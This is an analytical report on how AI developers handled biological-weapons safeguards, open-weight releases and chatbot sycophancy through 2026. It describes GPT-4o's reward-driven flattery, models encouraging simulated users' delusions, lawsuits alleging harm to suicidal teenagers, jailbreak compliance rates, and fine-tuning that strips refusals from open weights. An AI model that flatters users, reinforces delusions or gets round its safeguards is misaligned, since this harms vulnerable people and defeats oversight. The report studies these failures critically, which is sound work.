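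On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Other signatories included DNA manufacturers, life scientists and national security specialists, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wrote that "Congress should act this session", according to the text printed in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. An overview in Hindustan Times also lists Alexandr Wang of Meta as a signatory.

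The AI executives joined a campaign that others had started. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a screening bill in January (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support, and biosecurity-related incidents. The executives therefore acted after biosecurity incidents had occurred, though before any AI-assisted attack.

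Congress had still not passed a law by 12 November 2026. A week earlier, the White House had issued a narrower policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen all but the shortest orders. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

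The letter probably had little to do with this policy, since an executive order had already required it by a date about ten months before the letter appeared. NTI now wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. That would be too late to meet the signatories' target.

DNA manufacturers bear most of the cost of screening. Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A supplier that skips the checks may win the order instead. He and other manufacturers want a law partly because it would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors.

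Screening software need not be expensive. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists three free and open-source tools as well as commercial ones. Much of the remaining cost is probably staff time, because someone has to investigate a flagged customer and decide whether to fill the order. Hopkins also sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent it.

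A DNA screening law would cost AI developers almost nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety. They are asking another industry to pay for protection against a risk that their products increase. Gammack warns that AI-assisted design may make conventional screening less effective, which would force manufacturers to buy better tools. Google DeepMind has done some of the technical work itself. In autumn 2026 it introduced SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark for synthesised proteins.

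It would still be wrong to dismiss the letter as a way of shifting responsibility, because screening can stop an attacker who got advice from an unprotected model or from no model at all, which no AI company's classifier can do. A cheap measure may also be the best one available, but supporting it doesn't show what these companies would do if the best measure were expensive for them.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

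In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it intends to run as an independent non-profit. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the announcement. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. The lab will initially work to detect emerging biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

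The government's announcement mentions services from the companies but no cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind has promised research collaboration and says it will look to provide access to its models, but the announcement puts no value on its contribution. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) also describes the companies' share as credits.

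A credit worth £100 at the customer's price may cost the company much less to supply. If the computing cost £40, to pick a figure for illustration, £100 million of credits would cost £40 million if all of them were used, and less otherwise. The true cost could be higher than the computing bill if the company is so short of chips that it has to turn away paying customers. Credits may also bring the donors later sales, because researchers who build their systems around Claude or a GPT model may keep buying access. British taxpayers provide the cash, which, unlike credits, can pay salaries and rent.

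The commitment is nonetheless much larger than anything the companies are known to have spent through the Forum. It also came before any known AI-assisted biological attack, which is evidence that the companies take this risk seriously. But they have good commercial reasons to prefer this kind of safety spending to stricter classifiers. The lab will mostly let OpenAI and Anthropic show what their models can do for medicine, while a stricter classifier keeps customers from using those models.

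The lab was still being set up when the government announced it, so it has no results yet. If it succeeds, it will make outbreaks less deadly whatever their cause, but its initial programme doesn't require any company to change its models.

### The planned Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a body to set safety standards for the most capable models. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, their talks began before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed three days later that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

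The companies tentatively call the planned group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and in late September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan, citing people familiar with it. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the authority would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, which could reduce some of the vagueness in their frameworks.

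The planners modelled the authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a government regulator, and the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but dropped it from the plan after a draft executive order stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planners have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without such powers, it couldn't stop a member from ignoring a standard that had become too expensive to follow.

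It is also unclear who would join. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the planners don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the government scheme. The report also describes fears that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted another organisation would solve the problem, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

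The planners have not announced who would pay for the authority. If members pay fees and buy outside tests, the founding companies will bear a direct cost, though they already do much of this testing. A smaller company would have to build the same testing capacity with far less revenue. Strict standards could therefore both make the public safer and protect the founders from competition, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a particular rule was written for safety or to limit competition.

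## Developers that did not follow, or followed late

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had put stronger biological safeguards on their best models. Several other companies also build models that beat virologists on written tests. xAI reported similar filters in August 2025 but has since described them in weaker terms. Meta tests its models in detail, yet in October 2026 it let outsiders download a very large one. Chinese developers have signed safety commitments but also release powerful models for others to run.

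### xAI's filters

Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, seven weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. xAI published no model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards, and the programmer Willison (2025) complained about this at the time. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that the safety report was still missing.

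xAI's card is dated 20 August, 90 days after Anthropic activated ASL-3. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company called Grok's biology skills its "area of highest concern". With safeguards removed, the consumer version scored 71 per cent on the VCT's text-only virology questions, and the version for software developers scored 60 per cent. Human experts score about 22 per cent on the full test. xAI reported filters "across all product surfaces" against detailed help with critical steps towards a biological weapon, and similar filters for chemical weapons.

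Judging by its model card, xAI had caught up with the three leaders 19 days after Google's launch. But xAI didn't say in the card when it had switched the filters on. If they weren't running in July, xAI sold Grok 4 for up to six weeks without a protection that it later thought the model needed. It also gave no figures for how well the filters worked.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the four developers. A safeguard is "load-bearing" when a company relies on it, rather than on the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, to keep a product safe. The post rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence as decent and called xAI's claims dubious. It criticised xAI for not explaining what its filters were, and Google DeepMind for publishing almost nothing about its safeguards.

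xAI published the card after journalists had criticised the company and the European Union's duties for large models had begun. Either could explain the timing, so xAI's late disclosure is weaker evidence that higher stakes change behaviour than Anthropic's early action is.

xAI did recognise the danger in its policies. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), and again in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December, it accepted that models without safeguards could make it easier for bad actors to develop CBRN weapons. It also began to publish more about the filters. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it reported how often they missed forbidden questions. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it said they stopped "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge, though a determined attacker would probably not ask directly.

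xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI. Its publications have become more punctual. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the launch on 9 July 2026, and the card is dated five days later. But the company has made its statements about filters steadily weaker, from the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), in which it kept the original wording, to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

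| Card | Date | VCT score | Filters against biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI on Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 60% and 71%, text-only | "across all product surfaces" |
| xAI on Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 54.5%, text-only | Still on all product surfaces |
| SpaceXAI on Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 65.5% | The model "may be augmented" with them |
| SpaceXAI on Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | On "some deployment surfaces" |

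The company also changed its view of the risk. In 2025 it said it added the filters because Grok was strong in biology. In 2026 it rated Grok 4.6 below its own safety thresholds and said the scores indicated "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Yet Grok 4.6 scored three times as high as the human experts on the VCT. On the same test, SecureBio measured about 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" since ChatGPT agent. SpaceXAI did its own testing, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think Grok knows less virology than GPT-5.6 Sol.

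A developer could reasonably argue for a higher threshold on the grounds that the VCT overstates the danger, since the Massachusetts trial showed that novices gained far less in a laboratory than written scores would suggest. SpaceXAI doesn't make that argument or give the threshold in the biology section of the card, so readers of that section can't tell how close 67.4 per cent came to the threshold.

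### How well Grok refuses

Despite the weaker wording, Grok seems to have become better at refusing dangerous biological and chemical questions. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.6 refused all of those in SpaceXAI's own test sets, while Grok 4.5 had failed to refuse two or three in a hundred.

LatchBio, an outside evaluator, ran a harder test that mixed routine biological work with 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard, for example in mislabelled files. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. No other model that LatchBio tested scored above 50 per cent on both. This is a good result for a company with a reputation for carelessness, though Grok still failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks.

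LatchBio also found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, whereas other developers' models relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. A model that examines the files can detect a hazard that a filter looking for suspicious wording would miss. But if a developer relies almost entirely on the model to refuse, an attacker who gets around those refusals may face few other safeguards.

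SpaceXAI describes wrongly refusing harmless biology requests as a risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Anthropic had acted on nearly the opposite view in June, when it blocked most biology requests as a precaution. SpaceXAI also promised in the Grok 4.5 card never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models", advertising the absence of a safeguard that Anthropic had adopted. The promise looks like a criticism of Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic did tell users when it switched them to a weaker model.

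SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September and claimed a record on LatchBio's refusal test (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) gives the score as 62.4 per cent. Grok 4.6 had averaged 62.1 per cent on a measure that combines refusals with completed routine work. If both figures use that measure, Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 by only 0.3 percentage points.

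SpaceXAI's openness may also depend on the law. Transformer's July 2026 newsletter *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* mentions a lawsuit in which SpaceXAI's arguments against a California law could threaten AI transparency laws generally.

### Meta's ratings and Meta's weights

Meta had a written policy early enough for OpenAI to credit a Meta framework with shaping its own in April 2025. Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that a model reaches "high risk" when its capabilities could substantially contribute to a scenario that ends in catastrophe.

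Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, more than ten months after Claude Opus 4. Meta tested the model before and after adding protections, and credited its strong refusals on weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the system. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own service.

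The model scored about as well as its rivals on biology tests. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers an enhanced version, reports a score of 51.9 per cent on the VCT, compared with 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The enhanced version scored 60.9 per cent on the HPCT's pathogen questions, slightly below both. Meta rated it "moderate or lower risk" when deployed within Meta AI, partly because of the protections carried over from Muse Spark. OpenAI interpreted similar scores differently and applied its High safeguards to the model that received them.

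Meta had also resumed releasing weights, publishing those of the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model card, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. In early September Meta still planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided about version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

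On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has about 816 billion parameters. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) reports that Meta must approve each request to download the weights. But the licence lets approved users modify, redistribute and sell the model, so a person Meta turned away could get a copy from someone else.

Meta can't justify this release with its ratings for the hosted versions, because those ratings depend partly on guardrails that a downloader doesn't have to use. Under its own definition of high risk, Meta could release the weights if the model without those guardrails fell below the threshold. To show that, Meta would need to test the weights without the guardrails, including after retraining them to stop refusing requests.

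### Why classifiers don't travel with the weights

Most of the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT work only because the model runs on computers that the developer controls. This control also lets the developer fix a weakness for all users at once.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machines, so the developer doesn't see their questions. The developer may supply a classifier with the model, but it is a separate program that the user can leave out. If someone finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can correct its own copy but not the copies other people have saved.

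Of the layers that protected the hosted models in 2025, only refusal training can also protect a downloaded model, because its effects are stored in the weights. A user can undo this training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of helpful answers to forbidden questions until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model did.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models on data with dangerous biology removed. Substantial retraining on the missing material did not restore the knowledge. But the models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt, so a user with the right scientific papers could get round part of the protection. Filtering also denies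 the knowledge to vaccine researchers, and the developer can't exempt them as it can with a hosted classifier.

A developer can also test before release how dangerous an attacker could make its model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, gave it web browsing, and found that it still did worse than the company's o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below High. This is the right kind of test because it measures what attackers could do with the weights. The result holds only if the developer's attempt was at least as good as any that outsiders will make later, with better methods and cheaper computing.

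OpenAI also found that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology, but each developer can excuse a new release by pointing to the models released before it.

*Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes releasing models in tiers, with developers opening a model further only as it demonstrates safety. Meta's approval process is a weak version of this. A stricter version might give the weights first to companies that run models for others and agree to keep a classifier in place. That would cover many users, because very large models are expensive to run. An example setup for Muse Spark Open uses 32 high-end Nvidia chips, which an ordinary novice doesn't have but a well-funded group could rent.

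### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made some of the same promises as Western ones. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and others in agreeing to publish thresholds for severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. Their framework, published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross. When the laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models, it found none past a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. Anthropic had reasoned much the same way about Opus 4 two months earlier. Anthropic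 could turn on a classifier for its own product, but the Shanghai researchers didn't control most of the models they tested.

DeepSeek warned in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model that users could fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections, but it still released the weights.

Outsiders have found DeepSeek's protections weak. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test wasn't specific to biology, and an American agency isn't a neutral judge of American and Chinese products, but the gap is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in February that DeepSeek's model was worse than any other his company had tested at withholding rare information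 about biological weapons. His claim deserves more caution because he was describing a competitor and the test was unpublished.

By July 2026 the concern had shifted to Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Transformer called it a very good model that still lagged behind the best American ones, and wrote that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices" and tend to release their models' weights. Transformer was arguing for restricting chip exports to China, and cited no biological test of K3. SpaceXAI, a rival developer, provided better evidence of the model's general ability. On its internal test of writing software for AI chips, Kimi K3 scored 41.0 per cent, behind Claude Opus 5 but ahead of Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model this capable needs a public biology assessment, even though skill at programming chips doesn't show skill in virology.

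Releasing weights helps Chinese developers win users abroad who might not trust a service hosted in China. It also helps companies with few chips compete, since customers run the models on their own. Even a developer that took biological weapons very seriously would have these reasons to release weights. To follow Anthropic's example, a Chinese company would have to change how it distributes its product, which is a bigger sacrifice than losing a few biology customers.

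### The least protected capable model

American companies also release weights. On 16 October 2026, the day after Muse Spark Open, the American start-up Reflection published Beam under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Reflection deserves credit for publishing Beam's high scores on the HPCT and the VCT. The scores show that Beam has excellent written knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and people could download it and run it without any classifier less than 17 months after Anthropic put special protections on Claude Opus 4.

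This matters because a determined person can choose the model that refuses least. Suppose four of five equally capable models refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the fifth refuses half. The average refusal rate is 89 per cent, but someone who puts every question to the fifth model gets half of them answered, regardless of what the other four refuse. If the fifth is an open-weight model that has been retrained to stop refusing, the person asking gets nearly all of them answered.

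Safeguards on the protected models still prevent some harm, because some dangerous people will give up when a chatbot refuses. The hosted models may also be better than any downloadable model, particularly at newer skills such as predicting the properties of altered viruses. In that case a classifier delays an attacker until the open models catch up, which the Centre for Future Generations says takes only a few months. The delay is useful if governments use it to work on DNA screening and vaccines.

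The Massachusetts trial suggests that open models, like hosted ones, may be less dangerous than their test scores imply. If written advice is nearly harmless, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also given something up to prevent very little harm. If it is dangerous, they have changed their own behaviour a great deal but reduced the public's risk by much less.

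## Flattering and emotionally harmful chatbots

In April 2025, while Anthropic was preparing its strongest biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or agreeing could harm them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But a mother had already sued another company, Character.AI, over the suicide of her son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, and other developers later released products with similar risks.

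### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and OpenAI adjusted its personality every few months. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users gave a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

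OpenAI's automated tests of the model before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

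OpenAI relied on good numbers over a few people's impressions. The numbers deserved less trust than OpenAI gave them, because the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers people liked. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well in that trial.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about another day. OpenAI was responding to harm or annoyance among people already using the product, but it acted before any family had sued it over a death.

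OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised more testing, but didn't mention that testers had raised doubts. The second, on 2 May, admitted that they had, that a test had been missing, and that the decision to launch was wrong. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also acknowledged that it had reviewed general behaviour in a "less robust and formalized" way than the dangers it formally tracked, such as help with biological weapons.

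OpenAI handled uncertainty in the opposite way when it launched ChatGPT agent 12 weeks later, in July, adding biological safeguards although nobody had shown that they were needed. In April it had released an update because nobody had shown that it was harmful. Delaying that update would have had little downside, since users would merely have kept the older version for longer. The April mistake might have made OpenAI more careful, but its work on biological safeguards had begun long before. Because the same company made both decisions so close together, they are some of the better evidence that it treated the two risks differently.

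### How approval turns into flattery

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. In training, the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval counts for 10 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.71. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how a developer can train a model to flatter without asking for flattery. Several small changes, each harmless alone, could together give approval enough weight for the flattering reply to score higher.

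A chatbot trained on user ratings can become flattering even if users don't want flattery, as long as they press the thumbs-up slightly more often when an answer pleases them. Someone who follows bad advice may not discover the mistake for weeks, and by then is unlikely to change the rating.

Researchers had published evidence of the problem long before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, found sycophancy in five leading assistants and showed that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI responded within days of the first complaints, but it could have known of the weakness and built a launch test from its rival's research 18 months earlier.

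### What the lawsuits allege

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbot characters, some modelled on fictional or real people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that the company had failed to prevent the relationship or to respond properly when he mentioned self-harm. Other families later sued too. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlements, no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had contributed to the harm.

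The first such suit against OpenAI came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April at age 16. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* (Orlins), written by a lawyer sympathetic to the family, describes their complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the conversations continued. If that is right, OpenAI could detect the danger, but detection did not trigger an effective response. By contrast, its biological safeguards that summer could stop an answer and lead to a ban.

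OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argued he broke its terms of use and had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, years before he used the product. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. These points bear on what caused his death, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that the safeguards failed, because safeguards for people in crisis have to work for users who were already ill when they started using the product.

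OpenAI has conceded part of that charge. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it wrote that it had failed to block some content because its classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and that it was working to keep its protections reliable in long conversations. This admission is stronger evidence than anything in a complaint, because OpenAI had good reason not to exaggerate its own failures. It establishes that the protections had gaps, but not that a gap led to any particular death.

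Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, and five private complaints from about the same time. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

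Oregon sued OpenAI in November for at least $2 billion, accusing it of deliberately designing sycophantic replies to keep users hooked. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does not support the claim that this was deliberate, since it describes the sycophancy as a side effect the company failed to catch. But that excuse is weaker for a company that keeps rewarding its models for winning users' approval after learning about the side effect.

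One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Raine. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that the company never alerted them. OpenAI had introduced alerts for parents by then, but they work only when a parent has linked an account to the child's. If the allegation is true, the newer protections can still fail a teenager, as the older ones allegedly failed Raine.

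### How many users show signs of crisis

Lawsuits show the worst cases but don't tell us how common they are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million people use ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
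| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers are also uncertain, as OpenAI warned, because these conversations are rare and any detector makes some mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15 per cent.

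The estimates show that suicidal and psychotic people use ChatGPT constantly, so even a low rate of bad answers affects many of them. If one in a hundred of those showing signs of suicidal planning got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. The estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week. Some will tell a chatbot, and a good answer may help them.

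OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations. In those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version behaved as the company wanted 27 per cent of the time, and the October version 92 per cent. In those about suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Real failure rates would be lower, because the company chose cases that were hard for its models. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

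OpenAI made this large improvement within about two months of releasing the August version, which suggests that lack of testing had been a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. In October, six months after the GPT-4o update, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

### Whether rivals learned

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safety filters relaxed. An AI agent built by Anthropic played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, and another Claude model scored the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy.

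The more serious failures developed slowly. A model would first challenge a simulated user who seemed delusional and suggest getting help, but after the user ignored this for a few turns, it often began to encourage the delusion. All the models, including o3, did this at least sometimes, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did it especially often.

Opus 4, the model Anthropic had protected most heavily against biological misuse, was also one of the two most likely to encourage a user's delusions. Anthropic released it less than four weeks after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. That may have been too little time to retrain it, but Anthropic's researchers had been writing about sycophancy since 2023. They deserve credit for publishing a result that reflected badly on their product.

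The exercise is a limited comparison of products. The testers used the models without the extra instructions and filters that ChatGPT adds, and Anthropic warned that the absolute scores meant little because they depended on which situations the agent explored. GPT-5 wasn't available yet, and OpenAI (2025) said in its half of the exchange that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy.

These tests are still among the better examples of voluntary action on a problem that affects ordinary users. Both companies ran them before Raine's parents sued, and each let a competitor look for faults in its models. But they studied sycophancy alongside self-preservation and resistance to oversight, as a sign that a model's aims might be going wrong. They may have run the tests as much out of worry about more dangerous future models as about lonely users.

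Later comparisons have had mixed results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for tests of this kind, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed best overall, which suggests that both companies had made progress. But in a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to make amends, yet rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. If a developer makes its model less sycophantic, users may therefore prefer a competitor's.

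xAI measured sycophancy and then released a model that did worse. Its model cards put the rate at 7 per cent for Grok 4 and at about 20 per cent for Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. The company had adopted the test but evidently didn't treat the result as a reason to hold back the launch.

### Companions and Meta's rules

Some later products carried more obvious risks than a chatbot that flattered users by accident. On 14 July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued Character.AI, xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known, Ani, acted as a possessive girlfriend and became more sexual as the user earned points for affection. Five weeks after releasing this product built to deepen emotional attachment, xAI published the model card in which it reported filters against biological weapons.

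In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. OpenAI had failed to test for a behaviour that its own rules discouraged. Meta's failure was worse, because its staff had considered how a chatbot might talk to a child and approved written rules that allowed romance. The danger of children's attachments to chatbots had been in the news since Garcia's suit ten months earlier.

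Character.AI's troubles were widely reported, so xAI and Meta could have seen the problem without a new scientific test. They could have fixed it by leaving out a feature or deleting a sentence.

### Protections and the pressure that preceded them

Developers have since added many protections, most of them after lawsuits or questions from officials. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children.

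California followed with a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which was signed on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025.

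| Protection | Date | Pressure that came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Complaints from users |
| OpenAI reports sycophancy tests in the GPT-5 system card | August 2025 | Public criticism of GPT-4o |
| Meta restricts romantic talk and discussion of self-harm with teenagers | August 2025 | Reuters' report and a Senate inquiry |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine suit and the FTC's orders |
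| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Suits since 2024, the FTC's orders and California's new law |
| OpenAI begins predicting which users are under 18 | January 2026 | All of the above, with California's law now in force |

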